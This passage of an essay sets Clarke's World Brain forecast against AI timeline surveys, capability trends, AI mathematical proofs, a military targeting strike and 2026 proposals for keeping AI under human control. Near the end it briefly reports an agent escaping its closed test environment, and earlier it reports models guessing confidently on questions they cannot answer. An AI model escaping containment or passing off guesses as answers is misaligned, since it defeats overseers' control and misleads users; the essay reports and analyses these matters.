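| Heinlein | 4 | 7 | 1 | 36% |

Karnofsky thought the record was fine. It is better than the early dates for thinking machines would suggest, but the percentages are hard to interpret. Clarke's score would rise to 54 per cent if every ambiguous prediction were counted as correct, and fall to 40 per cent if they were all counted as wrong. Heinlein's score is based on only 11 clear cases. A prediction that telephones will get cheaper also counts as much as one that people will land on the Moon, and the markers had to estimate how difficult each prediction had been when they already knew the outcome. The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of other futurists later that year, thought the marking was too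 generous.

A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend greatly on who assesses the predictions. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor, judged 86 per cent of his own predictions for 2009 to be correct or nearly correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong to assess Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 found more than half of them false. Kurzweil made both sets in 1999, so the later predictions were harder, but that probably does not explain the whole difference.

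Even if Clarke's predictions were marked fairly, the score would be hard to apply to the World Brain forecast. Most of his checkable predictions concerned things like spacecraft and telephones, which engineers understood much better than they understood thought. He also did not attach probabilities to his dates, so nobody can tell whether he was right about as often as he expected to be.

### Kurzweil and the price of computing

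Kurzweil extrapolated from hardware. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the brain makes 20 million billion calculations a second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected falling prices to bring that much computing power down to $1,000 by about 2020. He allowed roughly another decade for the software and put human-level intelligence at 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would by then pass a strict form of Turing's test, with two hours of conversation instead of five minutes.

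The trend in computing prices was real, but the estimate of the brain's computing power was not much better than Clarke's. Moravec's figure, ten trillion calculations a second, is one two-thousandth of Kurzweil's. If computing at a given price doubles every 18 months, a 2,000-fold increase takes more than 16 years. In 2020 a graphics card costing about $700 could do some 30 trillion calculations a second, three times what Moravec thought the brain needed and less than a six-hundredth of what Kurzweil did. So Kurzweil's first date was late if Moravec's estimate is right, and much too early if Kurzweil's is.

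Hardware extrapolation still has an advantage over a guess, because other people can see which assumption to change. It also gives a reason to expect progress to continue. These advantages don't apply to the extra decade Kurzweil allowed for software, because he had no trend to base it on.

### What researchers have answered since 2012

Recent expert surveys avoid one fault of the early forecasts, because their organisers approached researchers who had not volunteered a date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported answers given in 2012 and 2013 by 170 people, including much-cited AI researchers, members of the Greek AI association, and participants in conferences on AI theory and general intelligence. Participants in the general-intelligence conferences gave the earliest dates, which suggests that organisers can change the result by choosing whom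 to invite.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of a more ordinary group, everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers such researchers gave to similar questions in 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers surveys from 2022 and 2023 that used much the same wording as the 2016 survey, which makes the three sets of answers easier to compare.

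| Survey | People | What machines must do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
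| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The dates in the last column combine many people's answers, and a typical respondent was very unsure. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of such machines by 2027. In 2016 respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave an even chance within 30 years, while those with degrees from North America gave an even chance within 74. Seniority and the number of citations made no clear difference to the forecasts.

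Between 2016 and 2022 the combined date hardly moved, then it came forward by 13 years in about 15 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Inviting more people didn't cause the change, because researchers from the four newly added conferences and journals answered much like those from the original two. But the same respondents' dates for the 32 tasks that appear in both surveys, from folding laundry to winning a mathematics competition, came forward by an average of only one year. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general impression of the field more than their view of any particular task, so the 13-year shift looks partly like a change of mood.

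Zhang and colleagues also went back to people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076 in three years. That group is too small to show that researchers in general had become more sceptical, but it does show how readily individuals change such dates.

These surveys make Clarke's chart look less eccentric. Respondents in 2023 gave a median 60 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession thirty years after machines could do every task. If machines can do every task by 2047, those thirty years end in 2077, three years before Clarke's date for machines that exceed human intelligence. He had no evidence for 2080 that those researchers would have accepted, and the match may be luck. But in 2023 a typical expert would have had little reason to think his date was too late.

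### One event, two dates

The wording of a question can change the answer more than news does. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two events should happen at nearly the same time. The combined answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap is five times the shift in forecasts that followed ChatGPT.

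Respondents asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This probably made them think of obstacles. Those asked about "every task" may instead have pictured a very clever program and overlooked physical work such as plumbing. If so, the occupation group's answer, 2116, is the more considered one, though thinking of one hard job after another may also have led them to overestimate the difficulty.

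The forecasts also depended on how people were asked to answer. Half of the respondents said how likely the event was within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the others said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. A consistent person would give the same forecast either way. In 2023, respondents who were given years put a 50 per cent chance of machines doing all tasks 34 years ahead, while those who were given probabilities put it 17 years ahead.

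The organisers also have to turn three numbers from each person into one curve for the whole group. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, separates this into fitting a distribution to each response and then combining the distributions, and both steps call for judgement. When Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 answers by a different method, the date for all tasks changed only from 2061 to 2058. A more serious weakness is that the curves they fitted always rise to 100 per cent eventually, so a respondent who thinks the event may never happen has no way to express that.

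The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) separates the question of whether artificial general intelligence will arrive from the question of when. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed. It then asked them to assume that this would happen and forecast the year. To qualify, a system had to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as a person, and outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

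The panel's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of it happening this century, with 2050 as the year if it did. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80 per cent, with 2047 as the year. The experts' 2050 is the year by which they gave a 50 per cent chance assuming it happens this century, so their overall probability for that year is only 40 per cent. An overall probability of 50 per cent needs a conditional probability of 62.5 per cent. The experts' conditional probability rises to 75 per cent by 2065, so it reaches 62.5 per cent in about 2057. That is the date to compare with the 2047 of the 2023 survey, although the panel left out physical work, which ought to have made its date earlier.

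Other forecasters were already expecting such machines much sooner. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) were highly uncertain but thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030, meaning a system as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Sarma and colleagues reported early in 2026 that prediction markets, and models based on the growth of computing power, had central estimates in the 2030s. They considered the shift towards earlier dates stronger evidence because different methods agreed on it. The methods are not fully independent, though, because people who bet in prediction markets can read the surveys and the models, and everybody reacts to the same new products.

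### Forecasts that came due within a year or two

A forecast for 2047 can't be checked in 2026, but forecasts of particular abilities can be, and recent ones have mostly given dates that were too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares eighteen months of predictions with what happened. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of those in September 2026, 28 years early, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

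Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He thinks he had expected the fast progress of 2024 to slow again. He was also misled by early improvements in scores, which look smaller than they are because a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20.

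Forecasting specialists did no better than AI experts. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters' skill comes largely from geopolitics, where it is usually wise to assume that little will change. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, though not by much. Things they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. They had an interest in sounding optimistic, but they also knew what their companies were about to release.

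One forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* failed even sooner. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test by 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of the problems.

One-year forecasts can be much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts by 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who were recruited through a newsletter and social media.

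| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after a new model | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
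| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These respondents' forecasts were close on mathematics and software, but too low by half on money. Half of the respondents also expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who gave later dates forecast the test scores about as well, or slightly better, so accuracy over one year gives little help in choosing between the dates. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much such scores have to do with replacing a surgeon.

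In the 1950s and 1960s, well-known researchers gave dates that were decades too early, but since about 2016 most forecasters have given dates that were too late, at least for mathematics, programming and writing. A reader who knew only the history up to 1990 would discount every early date, which has often been a mistake in the past ten years.

### Extending a measured trend

Forecasters in 2026 have many measurements to extrapolate from, whereas Simon and Newell had hardly any. The best known is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a chosen success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures it by giving models software tasks and recording how long each task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes for 80 per cent success. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel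 were at the time predicting 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

To get a date from this, a forecaster has to choose how fast the horizon doubles and how long it must be. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, applied the method to an automated coder, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one, because a new model had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

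A simplified calculation can use a working year of 2,000 hours. The horizon then has to double a little over nine times to grow from about three hours to one working year, and nearly eleven times to reach three working years.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | Mid-2029 | August 2030 |
| Three working years | About the end of 2029 | May 2031 |

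The four dates fall within two years of one another, while Clarke's counts of neurons give a range of ninety-odd years. Doubling is so fast that even a threefold error in the horizon moves the date by only six to nine months. Kokotajlo's median is earlier than any of the four because the doublings in his model can speed up.

But the table is based on the assumption that some finite horizon is enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted in August that this was unclear, and that people disagreed strongly about whether the doublings would accelerate. By then they preferred to measure how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. If programmers work one and a half times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The forecaster estimates how long this gain takes to double, then extends the trend to the level expected of an automated coder. This measure is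 closer to the event being forecast, but it relies on programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

### 2027 or the middle of the century

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculating that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4 per cent under the most aggressive version of their model.

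They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed the work down. They meant an AI that a company would choose, working alone, over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI would surpass the top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. Several simple extrapolations, including those based on research judgement and on the share of Anthropic's work done by AI, put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

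Other people brought their dates forward too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and notes that many sceptics remained. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the news to readers in the American government, under a headline saying that superintelligent AI might arrive the following year.

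Clarke's contemporary Good had argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. In their 2026 forecast, Lifland and his colleagues suppose that something of the sort has begun, and unlike Good they had measurements of it, though only from one company. They had failed to foresee the acceleration because, like most recent forecasters, they had been too cautious. But what happened in three months was so unlikely under their model that the model may not be a good guide to the next twelve.

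Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepted METR's findings but rejected the conclusion. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research. This is little evidence of whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon produce a machine superior to experts in everything else, because progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. An AI researcher can test an idea on a computer overnight, but a doctor testing whether a treatment prevents strokes has to follow patients for years. Tadepalli also thought much of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic having more computing power for experiments, in which case it would continue only as long as that computing power kept growing.

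This objection seems right about what METR's evidence covers. It doesn't show that the slow kinds of data are necessary, since a much better researcher might learn more from existing data. It also doesn't favour a date such as 2050 over 2030. The panel that gave 2050 answered six months before METR's report, and while its survey was still open, a model came within twenty minutes of the experts' forecast for the end of the year. The two groups also forecast different things, because the panel required a product on sale at a limited price and the agreement of most of its members.

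People will soon be able to check the forecast by Lifland and his colleagues that companies will have replaced their human researchers' work by the end of 2027. Most of the researchers who answered in 2023 will have to wait more than twenty years to find out whether they were right.

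## What exists in 2026, set against the two stages

Clarke's global library was due by 2010 at the latest, depending on how his chart is read. His World Brain isn't due until 2100, but the machines of 2026 do some of what readers expect of it. The chart's entries are only two words long, so a reader has to break each stage into conditions to judge it. The conditions in the table follow the usual account of the forecast, except for trusted editing, which was Wells's demand, not Clarke's.

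| Stage | Condition | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World Library | People in developed countries can reach it from home | Met, though not by 2000 |
| World Library | It covers all recorded knowledge | Partly met |
| World Library | Anyone may use it | Partly met |
| World Library | Competent editors check it | Partly met |
| World Brain | It contains the library | Partly met |
| World Brain | It reasons better than experts in nearly every field | Partly met, most clearly in mathematics |
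| World Brain | Anyone can consult it | Partly met |
| World Brain | It works on world problems | Partly met |
| World Brain | The world shares a single one | Unmet |

### The web as a World Library

In August 2000 the US Census Bureau found that about 42 per cent of American households had an internet connection. Across developed countries, roughly three people in ten used the internet. A forecast of home access by 2000 was therefore a few years early. By 2010 the American figure had reached 71 per cent, which fits the later reading of the chart. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 94 per cent of people in high-income countries were online in 2025. Worldwide, about 6 billion people were online and 2.2 billion were not.

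Coverage has lagged behind access, mainly because of copyright. In 2010 Google counted about 130 million different books in the world, and by 2019 it had scanned more than 40 million. An American appeals court ruled in 2015 that Google could copy books to make them searchable and show short extracts, but readers can't read most of the modern ones in full. In the United States, only books published before 1931 were certain to be out of copyright in 2026. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, tried lending scans of printed books it owned, normally to one reader at a time per copy. Publishers sued, the archive withdrew more than 500,000 titles, and the same appeals court ruled for the publishers in 2024.

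Clarke's own *Profiles of the Future* is an example. Readers can search it for a phrase, which is how they came to look for the World Brain on page 233, but in Britain the text stays in copyright until the end of 2078, two years before the chart's date for machines cleverer than people. Clarke worried about encoding and indexing the world's documents, problems that engineers have largely solved. The real obstacle is copyright, and Wells came closer to recognizing it when he gave his editors the job of obtaining copyrights.

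Web pages also disappear. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 38 per cent of a sample of pages from 2013 were gone within ten years. Nobody has a duty to keep the complete memory for all mankind that Wells wanted, with copies on several continents.

Some governments restrict what people may read. China has blocked Wikipedia in every language since 2019, so a reader in Shanghai who knows which page to look for still can't open it without bypassing the block.

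Wikipedia is the nearest thing to a World Encyclopaedia. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched it on 15 January 2001, and it now has more than seven million articles in English and over 60 million in some 340 languages. Wells expected twenty to forty volumes, but the English text alone would fill more than 3,500 the size of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s. Volunteers write and correct the articles, most of them without formal credentials in the subjects they write about.

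Wikipedia has worked better than Wells would probably have guessed. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked specialists to compare 42 pairs of science articles, and they found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*. *Britannica* disputed the method. Even if the count was fair, it covered only science, where specialists mostly agree on what an error is. Under Wikipedia's rules, editors should not cite one Wikipedia article as a source for another. The rule is sensible, but Wells wanted an encyclopedia with far more authority.

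### What a language model keeps of the library

Developers train language models on a large part of the web, so a model contains the library in some sense. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, consists of about a trillion numbers, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion fragments of text. The model takes up about 1 terabyte at one byte per number, while the text takes up about 62 terabytes at four letters per fragment. Lossless compression can shrink text a good deal, but not to a sixtieth of its size, so the model cannot hold all of it word for word. Training preserves mostly what recurs often or helps with prediction, so a model may not retain an obscure date.

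Many models can also search the web while they work on an answer. They then consult outside sources much as a person does, and run into many of the same access restrictions and gaps.

A model that has neither retained a fact nor found it can either decline to answer or give a plausible guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often each happens. In November 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In late October the rate was 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

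These percentages are shares of the questions a model can't answer correctly, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose two models can each answer 60 questions out of 100. A model that guesses on 59 per cent of the other 40 gives about 24 wrong answers, which is 28 per cent of the answers it gives. A model that guesses on 4 per cent gives one or two, or less than 3 per cent. The second model would be a tolerable reference book and the first a poor one, although both contain the same number of facts.

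Wells wanted an account of the world that people could rely on without checking it. His volumes would also have contained mistakes, but every reader would have had the same text, so a specialist who noticed a mistake could have had it corrected for everyone. A model composes a new answer for each person, so a specialist who would spot an error rarely sees it. The low rates for Google's models suggest that developers can greatly reduce guessing, but this doesn't settle who checks the remaining answers.

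### Mathematics beyond the experts

Recall and reasoning have turned out to be quite separate abilities. OpenAI made the model that guessed so often, and it also has models that solve problems mathematicians could not.

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. Waves may pile up very high at one moment, but according to the conjecture they can't stay that high for long, so the peak is usually much lower. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The Chinese technology site DoNews reported that OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026, using a newly constructed auxiliary equation, and had a computer-checkable version the next day (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*). Two other well-known conjectures follow from the result.

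A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed a month later. This conjecture of 1859 is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude. He released it on 20 November without an ordinary paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

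Other mathematicians certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Finally, several programs, written in different languages, checked the proof itself. Two of these programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming the usual foundations of mathematics.

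None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions of the proof in ordinary writing ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read 20 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need more than fifty years to finish. Wiener warned that people might understand a machine's work only long after it mattered. Here the delay does little harm, because the checking programs work as fast as the machine that found the proof, and people can use the theorem while still trying to follow the argument.

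But that requires an exact statement that people can agree on in advance. Nobody can write down "end the famine" in a form that a program could check a plan against, so a government that received a 250,000-page plan would have to trust it or ignore it.

The two discoveries also differed in how much people were involved. According to a *Quanta Magazine* article summarised by Torres, Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, while most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in early October came from a single prompt. Alpöge's method resembles the partnership Licklider proposed, whereas in OpenAI's people mostly chose the questions.

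*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives figures for that release. OpenAI put about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372. The model completely solved about 234 of those (63 per cent), or 6 per cent of all the problems it tried. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. The 6 per cent success rate is better than it sounds, because mathematicians had left these problems unsolved and a failed attempt also costs little.

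OpenAI seems to have realised that proofs are not yet knowledge that people can use. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the local smoothing proof, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who organise groups to understand the manuscripts. Wells had planned much the same job for his editors.

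Machines have begun to do some of the editing too. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, a mathematician posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by a different author without AI, and that within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

Machines therefore now surpass the best human experts in parts of mathematics. This is still well short of superintelligence, and mathematics is an unusually favourable field because a model can practise with a reliable check after every attempt. In medicine and politics, checks are slower and less certain. The condition has been partly met, much earlier than the chart's date of 2080.

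### Who asks, and about what

More than a billion people, about one in eight, use AI. Most of the 6 billion people online could use it, often for free, though some companies don't offer their models in every country. AI goes well beyond Clarke's document service, which required the reader to know a long number. A farmer can now describe a sick goat in ordinary words and ask what to do.

The leading companies, however, keep stronger models for their own use, at least for a time, so their staff have a better adviser than anyone else. Clarke did not anticipate this in his account of the library, where he assumed that everyone who could dial the number would get the same page.

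People put world problems to these machines, but mostly piecemeal. Altman and Brockman, who run OpenAI, credit AI with speeding up scientific discovery and helping people find treatments for diseases. Another of the company's October results refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how quickly certain logical puzzles become harder as they grow. The result may eventually help with related planning problems, such as deciding which ships should supply which ports, but turning it into faster methods will take much more research. No government has announced that it has asked a machine to settle how much the present generation should give up for the next.

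### AI in the war room

In the story about Clarke's World Brain, the superpowers no longer needed their war rooms, but in 2026 the United States was using AI in an active one. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets.

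One strike that day hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children. Torpey (2026) reports that at least 123 children died, in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg of a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the review by 26 November, so the public knew its contents only through these officials.

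Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time, and in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. These statements are compatible with the officials' account, because software can work as its makers intended while the people using it trust it too much. By November Palantir was emphasizing civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

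A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Spending ten minutes checking each would take 167 hours, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. An army can find that many, so the pace alone did not make checking impossible. The accuracy of the records they checked against mattered more. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the site had changed and that nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. An officer who compared the recommendation with that record would have found that they agreed.

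So the failure was partly in the library, which had not been constantly revised as Wells had wanted. A fast machine working from an old record can reach the wrong conclusion sooner. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors caused by unchecked assumptions, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards.

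Maven's role was advisory, and people could refuse its recommendations. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks reviewers had so little time that it became hard to exercise meaningful control over the targets. He also points out that these systems find targets but don't assess whether more strikes will win the war. Maven did a great deal of work towards an aim that its users had not thought through. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still fighting.

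### Several machines and no common owner

Only the condition that the world should share one World Brain has failed completely. Several American companies compete to build the strongest model, Chinese companies are not far behind, and developers on both sides of the Pacific publish models that anyone can download and copy. In November, when the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to ask about the dangers of AI, he telephoned the heads of two companies and planned to call a third.

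This may be no great loss. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", a worry that Wells's monopoly raised. The argument also suits a company with competitors to overtake, and they also argue in the same document that competition needs limits.

It proposes two principles, quoted in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). There should be "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a measure. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10.

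The score is attractive because developers can calculate it. But a model can improve its predictions by retaining more facts as well as by reasoning better, so the score doesn't distinguish the library from the brain. It also doesn't measure whether people can control the model. OpenAI partly allows for this, because it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

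Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check it or set a penalty for breaking it. Downes thinks it amounts to having no limits. That seems too harsh, since a company that really had to demonstrate its safeguards might have to stop. But as written, the proposal would let companies judge their own demonstrations.

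OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed down a little on their own. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed test environment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes Amodei's call for a "speed limit" and Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. If a rival kept working, and the length of task its models could complete doubled every four months, that length would grow by about 27 per cent in six weeks. A company can accept such a delay once or twice, but it will be reluctant to do so regularly unless the others do the same.

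Burnham wants governments to make the agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his principle that people must always keep control of AI systems, along with four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and they should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check their work. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and is kept from people who would misuse it. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on these lines.

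The first guardrail is the hardest because nobody knows how to guarantee it. Britain's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham the day before. In the passage reproduced in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute reports that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence that this speeds up development. It calls how far the process will go "highly uncertain". The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

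In the war-room story, cooperation came before the machine, but in 2026 the machines already exist and governments are still discussing how to cooperate on them. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January 2027, early in Britain's year as G20 chair.
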